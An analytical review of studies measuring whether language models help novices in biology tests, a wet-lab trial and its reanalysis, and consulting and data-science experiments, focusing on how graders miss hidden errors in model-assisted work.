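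False passes are still possible on a keyed test because people can guess, but lucky guesses don't depend on how well people write. On the capabilities tests, participants had to pick out all the correct statements from a list of four to ten. Random ticking would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten. The control arm scored 5% on the virology test, no better than random ticking would score on the shortest questions.

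Marking against a key also doesn't show whether a participant found the answers online. A few participants came across questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Finding answers online is unlikely to explain the fourfold gain on the pathogen test, since SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists that test among those SecureBio keeps private.

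Answers to the free-text set, World Class Biology, more closely resemble a plan. According to SecureBio, its rubric lists what an answer must and must not contain. A long answer full of guesses could therefore include some of the required content and still fail for a wrong claim, but only if the rubric's writers anticipated that claim. Assisted novices outscored the control arm on this set too.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asks for working designs and code, and recommends checking them with software because it considers grading by people or models too subjective. But software can be too strict. When the team ran scripts written by o4-mini on a real laboratory robot, all three experiments produced the right DNA, a higher success rate than for the same task in simulation. The most common mistakes in the scripts were wrong names for equipment and wrong commands for one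 part of the robot, and the model fixed them as soon as it was given the error message. An automatic marker that fails a script for such a mistake would understate how much the model helps someone who can test the script on a robot.

For the three capabilities tests, Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements a participant would have to add or remove to match the key. The assisted arm was closer to the key on this measure too, at every checkpoint. Separate counts of additions and removals could have tested part of the hypothesis, because a missing statement resembles an omission from a plan and a wrongly ticked one resembles a false detail. But the published analysis combines the two, so it does not show whether models mainly helped novices find what they had missed or reject what was wrong.

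### From a correct option to a complete plan

Choosing from a list of options leaves out some of the work of planning. Someone writing a plan must first notice that a decision is needed, but participants given a list can see which possibilities to consider and can reach an answer by elimination, as one unaided participant described doing. They also cannot submit a vague step, because each statement is already specific.

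Errors also compound in a plan. Suppose a plan requires five independent decisions, each as hard as a question on the pathogen test. At the trial's rates, an assisted novice would get all five right 1.2% of the time, and an unaided novice 0.0012% of the time. The difference between the arms would shrink from 31 percentage points on one question to 1.2 points on the whole plan, while the ratio would grow from 4 to almost 1,000. Real decisions are not independent, and many are easier than these questions. Still, novices could gain a lot on single questions even if almost nobody in either arm could write a workable plan. Active Site's laboratory trial, for example, found no significant gain in novices' completion of the core laboratory work.

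SecureBio's researchers acknowledge similar limits. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, Cai calls the virology test "pretty limited" because it measures a model's answers only in single exchanges. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes ABC-Bench as covering only some steps in a longer process.

Long-Form Virology was the most plan-like task in the trial, and the only one on which assisted novices did not score higher. Participants had two hours to study and then up to 11 hours to complete six connected parts of a design. The two arms did equally well on the first part. The assisted arm did better on the fourth, and the control arm did better on the second, third and fifth.

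If graders rewarded polished but invented answers, the assisted arm's score was most likely to be inflated on this task, which was graded with a rubric instead of an answer key. The total scores show no sign of inflation, but this is weak evidence because the task had only about 15 participants and an unusual design. Everyone received the main scientific paper on the method, so the control arm already had the most useful source. Zhang and colleagues think this turned a literature search into a reading exercise, which would leave less for a model to add.

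The instructions for human participants mistakenly left out a request that accounted for three of the ten rubric items in the last part. The researchers marked people on the other seven items but standalone models on all ten, so their scores on that part are not directly comparable. The two human arms had the same instructions and can still be compared with each other.

### What participants wrote about their work

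Zhang and colleagues also had a language model label participants' notes and reflections, without giving it the trial arm. These texts mostly describe how people worked, so they are only indirect evidence of the errors in participants' answers.

Assisted participants wrote an average of 92 words per response, compared with 41 in the control arm. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, the gap was 38 words. Their notes more often contained step-by-step lists and mentioned more sources. The notes were also slightly less clear and, for their length, used slightly fewer technical terms. A grader who can recognize a model's influence would more likely do so from length and structure than from jargon.

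Assisted participants were more confident than control participants, but they overestimated their accuracy. When they said they were 100% sure, they scored about 45% on average, compared with about 35% for equally sure control participants. Confidence was therefore a somewhat better guide to accuracy in the assisted arm, but a grader who took a confident tone as a sign of accuracy would still make many mistakes there.

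The trial's closest measure of errors is a set of labels for mistakes that participants described correcting, and no one counted the errors that remained. In the adjusted analysis, notes from the assisted arm were 37 percentage points more likely to describe correcting a major error, with an interval from 6 to 67 points. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that error correction helps explain the uplift. It could also mean that the assisted arm had more errors to correct, some of them from the models.

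These estimates are also hard to reconcile with the simple counts. In the adjusted analysis, the label for summaries that drop important details or introduce inaccuracies is 40 points more common in the assisted arm, a difference that is not significant. Yet fewer than 3% of assisted participants received that label. The adjusted estimate for minor corrections is 33 points higher in the assisted arm, but the simple count is higher in the control arm (12% of participants against 4%). The researchers warn against using the simple counts to compare the arms. Even so, disagreements this large make the error labels poor evidence for or against the hypothesis, whereas the difference in length appears in both analyses.

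Participants' reflections help show how model errors arise. One participant found that a model looked for the best-matching answers and so omitted other correct ones. Another, working on the long virology task, found the model good at organizing data but still had to check every number against the original record. A third noticed that Claude's answer treated a substitution as acceptable while Gemini's explained how it could ruin the experiment, so the participant searched elsewhere to settle the question. Comparing models helped expose that error, but it would not help if they all made the same mistake.

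Unaided people also make errors other than omissions. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the biologists who attempted ABC-Bench without AI ruled out usable options too early and made logic errors in their programs. Coding tasks may encourage such errors, since a program with an obvious gap usually won't run.

### Right answers lost and wrong answers fixed

Novices with models often scored lower than a model working alone. A little arithmetic shows what they must have done to the models' answers. Let m be the share of questions that a model gets right alone, k the share of those right answers that the novice keeps, and r the share of the model's wrong answers that the novice corrects. The assisted novice's score, a, is then

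> a = k·m + r·(1 − m)

On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2% and assisted novices scored 25.3%. The novices therefore lost about half of the right answers this model could have given them, or more if they corrected any of its errors. On LAB-Bench, they lost at least 30%.

The "lost" answers include right answers that a novice never saw. Novices couldn't know in advance which model would do best, and those using a weaker one had fewer right answers available. Participants may also have asked about only parts of a question, whereas the researchers gave the standalone models the whole question and all the options.

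On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, assisted novices outscored the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%. If they started from that model's answers, they must have corrected at least 8% of its wrong ones. But this set had only 18 tasks, with one participant on each, and was one of the two sets whose questions were available online.

On the pathogen test, assisted novices scored 41.3% and the average model scored 41.1%. The novices may have copied the models' answers, but they would have scored about the same if they had discarded a fifth of the right ones and corrected about 14% of the wrong ones.

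Zhang and colleagues attribute the lost answers to poor use of the models, including too little trust in them. They associate greater deference to the models with better scores. About 83% of assisted participants described trying to verify a model's output, and 52% said they were unsure which model's answer to believe. A novice who checks a correct answer against a confusing web page may end up rejecting it, though the same caution would help if the model were wrong.

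Novices therefore probably introduce some of the errors in assisted plans themselves. The biologists in Anthropic's trial of Mythos Preview made about as many critical failures as the model alone, perhaps because biology PhDs are less likely than novices to discard good advice.

When a model is right more often, its user has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to lose by overruling it. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a prerelease version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% on the full virology test and 56% on the molecular biology test without human help. Both scores are far above those of the assisted novices, although the trial used only 60 of the 322 virology questions.

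### Errors planted in an AI's plan

To see whether people notice flaws in a model's plan, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted some. They asked 214 people to review a plan and a finished draft for each of five writing tasks, all produced in advance with GPT-4o. Three plans contained one planted error each, which carried over into the draft:

- A plan for analyzing product reviews had an incorrect step.
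- A plan for reorganizing the minutes of a council meeting lacked an essential step.
- A plan for summarizing a news article included irrelevant steps.

Participants wrote feedback on each plan and draft, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The researchers then checked whether the feedback identified the planted error or accepted a sound plan. Participants were generally better at accepting good work than at finding planted errors, even though they had the source documents and the topics required no specialist training. These conditions made their task easier than that of a novice reading a model's biology protocol.

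Some participants had to answer questions about the plan before giving their feedback. One group identified an assumption behind a step, another considered what would happen if a crucial step failed or changed, and a third did both. The group that only identified an assumption was the most accurate and accepted the fewest flawed plans. Its advantage was statistically significant only over the group that considered a failure or change, not over participants who answered no questions. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, but it did not produce the best results.

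The adjusted results appear to contradict this. They put accuracy at 33% for the group that looked for assumptions, 42% for the group that did both exercises, 52% for those with no questions and 58% for those who imagined a failure. This order is the reverse of the one in the raw results. The adjusted analysis also makes people more accurate on the tasks with planted errors, rather than less. The analysis most likely predicted wrong responses instead of right ones. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives 67%, 58%, 48% and 42%, which restores the original order. If this explanation is right, people who reviewed the plans without extra questions misjudged about half of them.

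The experiment cannot show whether a missing step is easier to notice than a wrong one, because each kind of error appeared in a different task. A reader might have missed the gap in the council minutes because it was an omission or because the minutes were long and dull. Planting each kind of error in otherwise identical plans would separate the two explanations.

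## The Active Site laboratory trial and its reanalysis

A laboratory can expose errors that people reading a plan would miss, because a wrong step usually ruins the experiment. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices do laboratory work and judged them by what they produced. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to language models did not significantly raise the share who completed the work. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of the participants' notebooks and chats. It found that many participants who had seemed to lack manual skill had been trying to assemble the wrong parts.

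### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to the control arm and 77 to the assisted arm. Everyone worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week.

Participants in the assisted arm could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. In the control arm, filters blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. Only four control participants later reported using AI, and excluding them from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

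The trial had five tasks. Three made up the core workflow: keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

Success depended on measurements of the samples, such as whether the cells were alive and whether the DNA had the right sequence, so a chatbot's polished prose could not raise anyone's score. Staff mixed samples from the two arms before testing them, so the assessors could not tell who had used a model.

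| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| Whole core workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only nine people completed the core workflow, five in the control arm and four in the assisted arm. The ratio between the arms was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. With so few successes, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit but weak evidence against a modest one.

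The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where assisted participants succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates was statistically significant only among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and the test was one-sided, meaning it could detect only a benefit.

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated a 1.4-fold uplift on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the language models helped at all. For the core workflow, the estimate was 1.3-fold, even though the assisted arm had done slightly worse.

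The estimate for the workflow is higher than the raw ratio because the statistical model uses results from every task to estimate the benefit on each one. This pooling makes sense if language models help to a similar degree with all laboratory work. If they gave good advice about keeping cells alive but bad advice about assembling DNA, success with the cells would inflate the estimate for the workflow, which requires both.

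### Getting further without finishing more often

Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than pipetting into a total of 22 steps. The assisted arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of them, all except the final step of DNA assembly. Active Site counted the steps differently in its own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and reported 16 out of 17, with the same exception.

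This is less decisive than it sounds, because anyone who completes a late step also counts as having completed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist through its later steps. In addition, eight of the 22 steps show only that participants had begun, by starting a task, thawing the cells or requesting materials of any kind. A participant can get that far with a wrong answer from a model. In DNA assembly, assisted participants submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but the two arms requested the right materials at similar rates.

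The lead disappeared in the later stages. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues set a milestone short of full success for each task. In DNA assembly, for example, the milestone was one product with no more than ten errors in the regions that mattered, while full success required two products with no errors in those regions.

| Task | Internet only: reached milestone | Internet only: finished | With models: reached milestone | With models: finished |
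|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 49 | 42 | 58 | 53 |
| DNA assembly | 18 | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| RNA measurement | 7 | 5 | 14 | 8 |

In DNA assembly, 78% of the control participants who reached the milestone went on to finish, compared with 55% of the assisted ones. With so few people, that gap could easily be chance. It could also appear without the models harming anyone. If a model helps weaker participants reach a milestone they would not have reached alone, and they then fail to finish, the assisted arm will have more people at the milestone but a lower finishing rate among them. Some participants may also have run out of time, or the model's advice may have been good enough to make one imperfect product but not two perfect ones.

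Virus production is missing from the table because participants could succeed at the task without reaching its milestone. Ten people in each arm reached the milestone, but 14 assisted participants and nine controls succeeded at the task. The milestone and the final test measured different things, and the researchers had lowered the final test's threshold to a fifth of its original level. They lowered it after the study, but before they knew who was in which arm, because they had supplied too little material for the original target to be fair. Whether the models seem to help with this task depends on which measure one uses.

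The full workflow is harder to complete than any single task because the same person has to succeed at everything. In the assisted arm, 12 people finished DNA assembly and 14 produced the virus, but only four did both. In the control arm, 14 finished DNA assembly and nine produced the virus, and five did both. The assisted arm had more successes on these two tasks, 26 against 23, but they were spread over more people. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants could change the workflow result.

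### A lenient check on one step

DNA assembly began at a computer. Participants had to choose the right parts from a stock list of 17 and a suitable method of joining them, then join them by hand. They could work out the right choice from information they already had, so a language model should have helped them choose.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans looked closely at the choice of parts. Of the 77 people in the assisted arm, 60 had requested parts. The original trial recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 of those 56 finished the task. The other 44 appeared to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

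Many of the 56, however, had requested other parts along with the right ones. Someone who requested everything on the list would have passed. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore checked the notebooks to see which parts each person had used in their last attempt. Only 33 had used the right parts, and four of those had used the wrong method, leaving 29 whose attempt could have worked.

| Assisted participants who requested parts | Judged by their requests | Judged by their notebooks |
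|---|---|---|
| Wrong parts or method | 4 | 31 |
| Sound choice, but failed later | 44 | 17 |
| Finished | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate after a sound choice | 21% | 41% |

More than nine in ten of the people who failed did so at the bench, judging by their requests. Their notebooks, however, suggest that about two thirds had made a choice that could not work at any level of skill.

The original check accepted 23 of the 27 people who went on to use wrong parts, so as a test of whether people would use the right ones, it had a false-pass rate of 85%. Even the hurried evaluators studied by Wen and colleagues had a lower false-pass rate. Hong and colleagues had defined the step as requesting the correct materials, and the 56 had done so. The mistake is to treat a request as proof that people knew which parts to use.

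A grader of written plans can make the same mistake. If a rubric gives a point for naming the right material, a plan that lists six candidates earns the point if one of them is right. The answer-key trial by Scale AI and SecureBio avoided this in its multiple-answer tests, where participants had to tick every correct statement and no others.

The 41% figure is an upper estimate of how often the bench work would succeed. The people who chose the right parts may also have been more careful at the bench, in which case the other 31 would have done worse even with the right parts. The coding also covers only the last attempt. Someone could have started with the right parts, failed to join them, blamed the parts and switched to wrong ones. If five of the 31 had done that, the success rate would be 12 out of 34, or 35%.

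If all 60 had made a sound choice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12. Better advice on this one decision could therefore have roughly doubled the assisted arm's success rate at DNA assembly, to about 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm.

### How much was the model's fault?

The notebook counts don't show why people used what they did. A participant might have asked a poor question or overruled a correct answer, as novices in the answer-key trial evidently did. But Rodriguez and colleagues also read the chats, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and responded badly to poorly written prompts. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, similarly said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

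Hong and colleagues had also noticed this problem, and reported that models frequently generated incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly. But they also reported a step count in which nearly everyone who requested parts had passed, and a reader relying on that count would have thought the bad advice did little damage.

Finding bad advice in the chats takes a lot of work. In a post for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers listed this as an open problem for future trials, asking how anyone could find a model's errors in hundreds of pages. Rodriguez and colleagues made this easier by picking a single decision with a known right answer and a written record of what each person did.

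A wrong choice of parts is harder to spot than an omission or a vague step. A plan that names two parts and a joining method looks complete, and a grader would have to examine the parts themselves to find that they don't fit. The hypothesis predicts this kind of hidden error in assisted plans, and nearly half of the assisted participants who requested parts made it. However, unaided novices can also pick the wrong parts.

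### Comparing choices in both arms

The counts of 60, 33, 29 and 12 all describe the assisted arm. Recoding cannot change the final result of DNA assembly, because that result depends on how many participants made products that passed the laboratory's tests (12 assisted and 14 controls), not on what they had requested. It can change how much the models appear to have helped people choose. To measure that help, researchers need to judge the control arm's choices in the same way, using its notebooks.

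The answer could go in either direction. The table compares the assisted arm's real figures with three invented ones for the control arm.

| Arm | People with a sound choice | Share of the arm | Success rate after a sound choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted (actual) | 29 | 38% | 41% |
| Control, if models helped people choose | 20 | 26% | 70% |
| Control, if models made no difference | 29 | 38% | 48% |
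| Control, if models misled people | 40 | 53% | 35% |

All three versions of the control arm end with 14 successes. If only 20 controls made a sound choice, the models helped people choose, but the assisted arm then lost that advantage during the lab work. If 40 did, the models led people to choose wrong parts that they would have avoided with a search engine.

The original check may have been as lenient with the control arm, or more so. An unsure novice without a model might have requested extra parts to be safe, while a novice given a confident answer by a model might have requested only what it suggested. The check would then have overstated the control arm's performance and understated how much the models helped. Without comparable counts for both arms, the reanalysis can explain why many assisted participants failed, but it can't show whether they would have chosen better or worse without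 a model.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before this trial, biosecurity researchers had long argued about tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. If dangerous biology depends on it, a chatbot that answers questions well may still be little use to a novice. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* argues that laboratory skills come from hands-on mentorship and that assessments of AI risk neglect them. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, cautions in Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting DNA or RNA into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the same article, nobody can learn from a textbook alone how to work out why a delicate experiment failed.

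Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already helped to partly erode the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) examines whether AI meaningfully lowers that barrier.

At first, the trial seemed to support the skeptics' view. Language models had raised novices' odds of a right answer 4.16-fold in the answer-key trial, but models of about the same generation produced no significant gain in finished laboratory work. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests they needed to see the techniques. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to consider them less helpful, while control participants increasingly thought a model would have helped them.

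But the results for individual tasks are hard to explain by manual skill alone. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet 55% of the control arm succeeded. Hong and colleagues describe this as much better than expected, although their own sample-size calculation had assumed 53%. The DNA assembly results were much further from the assumptions. The calculation had assumed success rates of 58.5% without models and 85.5% with them, but the actual rates were 18% and 16%. The models were expected to help most with this task, which was also the one that began with a choice on paper.

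The reanalysis adds evidence that manual skill isn't the only barrier, but it doesn't show that manual skill is unimportant. Of the 29 people who made a sound choice, 17 still failed. Some may have received bad advice about later steps, but others probably needed more practice.

If novices fail because they lack manual skill, a better chatbot may not change much. But failures caused by a chatbot naming the wrong part could disappear with the next model.

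Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the assisted arm would complete the core workflow. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

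In a second survey, after the forecasters had learned the results, 26 of the 65 respondents lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The respondents' median forecast for the assisted arm in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was only 7%. A forecaster who had attributed the low success rate to poor manual skills would have good reason to raise that forecast after reading the reanalysis.

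### What newer models change

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made. In their example, a 2025 model recommends the wrong parts and method, and a 2026 model gets both right. The newer models also do better with low-quality prompts, which novices often write. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future trials could find greater uplift.

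That expectation is reasonable, but the finding is about the models' advice, and only a new trial can show how many more novices would finish. The estimate of 25 successes in DNA assembly instead of 12 gives some idea of how better advice on choosing parts might help. A better model might also help with the later steps or get more people started, since 17 assisted participants never requested any parts.

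A new trial that kept the old check would have trouble detecting the improvement, because the check already passed 56 of 60 people (93%). If a 2026 model led everyone to the right parts and method, the recorded rate could rise by only 7 percentage points, even though the true share of sound choices would rise from 48% to 100%.

The results of such trials also become outdated quickly. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while Active Site's participants were still in the laboratory. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but METR describes finding capable staff as a bigger obstacle than money.

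### Other laboratory studies

Earlier hands-on studies were much smaller. In December 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory published *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a pilot in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1. On the first attempt, three of the five participants with o1 completed the experiment, compared with one of the five controls. After a second attempt, the total for the o1 group was four. The paper gives the control total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

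The pilot's numbers are too small to show uplift, and experts helped anyone who got stuck, sometimes with writing a prompt. Its most useful observation comes from preparatory work, in which a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A novice at the machine notices this error at once, but someone grading a written plan might never notice it, because many machines do have red buttons.

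The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, but participants then complained that its answers were too detailed and slowed them down.

Hindustan Times reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found in December 2025 that major models could reliably generate protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A beginner may still be unable to follow a written protocol that an expert could. Hong and colleagues cite a report from the institute among earlier studies of hands-on work. They describe such studies as rare and either very small or short.

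The Los Alamos researchers recommend dividing an experiment into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Active Site did this between some of its tasks. For instance, it supplied the DNA for virus production so that nobody depended on their own assembly. Within DNA assembly, though, a wrong choice at the computer meant that the bench work that followed would fail. A future trial could record each person's final choice of parts and then give everyone the correct ones. This would measure the choice and the manual skill separately in both arms, without anyone having to reconstruct them from notebooks a year later.

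## Consultants and law students with and without a model

Graders' mistakes are easier to study in consulting and law than in weapons planning, because researchers can write a business problem with one right answer or look up whether a court case exists. In one consulting experiment, people with a language model were wrong more often than people without one, but graders rated the model users' work higher.

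### A business case that misled GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The experiment used GPT-4, then one of the best models available. About half the consultants advised a fictional company with three brands. Each wrote a 500- to 750-word memo telling the chief executive which brand to invest in and how to improve it.

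The company's financial spreadsheet looked complete, but interviews with insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers tested and revised the case so that GPT-4 would fail without careful guidance from its user. They then randomly assigned consultants to work without a model, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on writing prompts.

BCG consultants marked each recommendation right or wrong. In a separate exercise, other BCG consultants and business students rated the memos from 1 to 10 for clarity, coherence and persuasiveness. These raters did not know the right answer.

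| | No model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average rating, all memos | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Number of wrong memos | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Average rating, wrong memos | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Average rating, right memos | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |

(For the two assisted groups, the ratings of wrong and right memos are estimates. They add the model's adjusted effect to the unaided average.)

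Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 were still rated 1.8 points higher than those without it, and those who had also taken the course were rated 1.4 points higher. Both differences are only just statistically significant, because so few unaided consultants were wrong.

Memos with wrong advice written with GPT-4 were rated about 6.9 on average, almost a point higher than memos with correct advice written without it. Among memos written without GPT-4, those with correct advice scored only 0.6 points higher than those with wrong advice. Access to GPT-4 raised ratings by 1.0 to 1.5 points across all memos, so ratings depended more on whether the writer had the model than on whether the advice was correct.

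The comparison of wrong memos is weaker because the people who went wrong may differ between the groups. The 16% of unaided consultants who failed may have been the weakest, while GPT-4 probably also misled some good consultants who write well. The estimates partly account for this by adjusting for the rating of a memo each person wrote earlier without a model. The comparison of all memos does not have this problem, because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

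Applying a pass mark to the ratings would have made the model look helpful, even though it cut the share of right answers from 84.5% to 60%. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped and a memo needed a 7 to pass, about 30% of the unaided memos would have passed, compared with 58% of those by consultants who had GPT-4 and the course.

The prompt course seems to have worsened the mismatch between ratings and correctness. Consultants who took it were right less often than those who had GPT-4 alone but received higher ratings. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level. They also finished about 11 minutes sooner than the unaided group, which took 38 minutes on average. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". A planning trial that trains its assisted arm to write prompts could likewise get plans that look better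 but are no more workable.

### Were the raters fooled?

Nobody asked the raters whether the advice was right, so their high ratings of wrong memos were not strictly false passes. The assisted memos may well have been clearer and more persuasive, and they may also have had better ideas for improving the chosen brand, a part of the task that suited GPT-4.

If researchers in this experiment had used such ratings to measure whether the advice would work, they would therefore have reported a benefit where the model did harm. Graders in planning trials try to judge whether a plan would work, so they should do better than these raters. But a grader who can't tell whether a step is right may fall back on how coherent the plan seems. Wen and colleagues studied hurried evaluators who had to judge correctness, and these evaluators still accepted many convincing wrong answers.

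The memos were easy to judge for anyone who knew the answer. GPT-4, which had misled many of the consultants, also marked the recommendations right or wrong, and its marks matched the human markers' more than 97% of the time.

In the other half of the experiment, 385 consultants answered up to 18 questions to develop an idea for a new shoe. The work included listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. GPT-4 was good at such tasks, which had no right or wrong answers. Several kinds of grader found that using it improved the consultants' answers, but the size of the improvement varied.

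| What the graders rated | Graders | Gain with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to all 18 questions | Business students | 30–34% |
| Answers to all 18 questions | Shoe design experts | 36–39% |
| Answers to all 18 questions | GPT-4 | 17–19% |
| Single shoe ideas, for creativity | Shoe design experts | 12–14% |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues consider this agreement strong evidence that AI-generated content does not systematically fool graders. The agreement makes it unlikely that the result came from one odd panel. But nobody made or sold the shoes, and the graders could all have liked the same fluent prose.

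The ratings of single ideas are a better check, since the experts saw each idea on its own and were told to ignore grammar and spelling. These ratings still showed a gain, but it was well under half of what similar experts had found for whole answers. Good presentation may explain part of that difference. The difference could also have come from what the experts rated, because the single ideas answered only one of the 18 questions and the experts judged only their creativity.

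### Data science for people who could barely code

The consultants in that experiment were doing their own kind of work. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an experiment run in spring 2024, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data-science tasks outside their skills, which is closer to the position of a novice in a planning trial. Of the 573 people who began, 487 submitted both of their assigned tasks, and most of these had never coded or knew only the basics. The assisted arm used GPT-4, while the control arm got training in websites that programmers use. For comparison, 44 BCG data scientists did the tasks without AI.

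There were three tasks, and each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two:

- **Coding:** write a program to clean and combine two sets of sales data and find the top five customers. Graders gave weighted credit for each of ten steps.
- **Statistics:** correct a flawed analysis plan like those ChatGPT produces, interpret graphs and calculate probabilities. Graders used a weighted rubric for a mix of multiple-choice and written answers.
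- **Prediction:** rate how predictable each of a set of soccer matches was. The score depended on how close a consultant's numbers came to those of the nearest data scientist.

The table shows average scores in percentage points relative to the data scientists.

| Task | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 |

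All three gains were statistically significant. Control participants were less likely to hand in the coding task, but the gains remained after a check for dropouts. Even under extreme assumptions about who had dropped out, the gain in coding was at least 47 points.

It is less clear whether assisted consultants matched the data scientists. In their 2024 paper, Wiles and colleagues said that the consultants matched them in coding, because the 14-point gap was not statistically significant. But the data were compatible with anything from the consultants trailing by about 30 points to leading by 2. A newer version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, reports that assisted consultants as a whole did not perform as well as the data scientists, but that those who could already code matched them in coding and statistics.

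The coding score also doesn't show how few consultants got the right answer. Five of the 167 assisted consultants correctly identified the top five customers, and none of the 133 controls did. Wiles and colleagues had planned to use right answers as their main measure, but switched to the score for steps because so few consultants got the answer right. The gain is 49 points on the score for steps and 3 points on right answers. If the model made no difference, all five right answers would still come from the assisted group about 5% of the time.

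When every step is necessary, participants can easily earn high marks for steps and still get few right answers. Similarly, plans in Anthropic's virology trial earned many points despite their critical failures.

The two arms seem to have failed in different ways. *GenAI Doesn't Just Increase Productivity. It Expands Capabilities* (Sack, Krayer and colleagues, 2024), BCG's own account of the trial, reports that people without GPT-4 often got little further than opening the files and cleaning the first few entries. A reader would see at once that such work was unfinished. Consultants with GPT-4 got through most of the steps, but nearly all of them still reached a wrong answer. They handed in their work after an average of about 70 of the allotted 90 minutes, which suggests that many thought they had finished.

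This fits the hypothesis that unaided work has visible gaps and assisted work has hidden errors, but Wiles and colleagues did not sort the failed steps into missing and wrong ones. An assisted consultant could also have skipped a cleaning step, and that omission would be hard to see in a program that runs.

Fluent writing could not have inflated the coding or prediction results, since a program either handles the data correctly or does not, and the prediction score compares numbers. The statistics results are more doubtful because a newer version of GPT-4 graded the written answers, and a model might give higher scores to answers written with its help. Wiles and colleagues report that a data scientist rigorously validated the grading.

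The prediction task shows the limits of a novice's benefit most clearly. Consultants who could already code gained about 27 points from GPT-4. Those who had never coded gained 9, which was not statistically significant, although they gained 55 points on the coding task. The difference between the two groups in prediction could be chance, but it makes sense because the task required people to work out what was being asked. Sack and colleagues write that GPT-4 tended to misunderstand the goal when someone pasted in the whole task, and that consultants using it were more likely to be led astray than those working without it.

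But assisted consultants were also 15 percentage points more likely to choose machine learning and apply it properly, which earned extra credit on a separate rubric for method. A consultant misled by GPT-4 could therefore still earn points for using an advanced technique. Scoring the trial only on method would not have distinguished a good model of soccer results from an advanced one that answered the wrong question.

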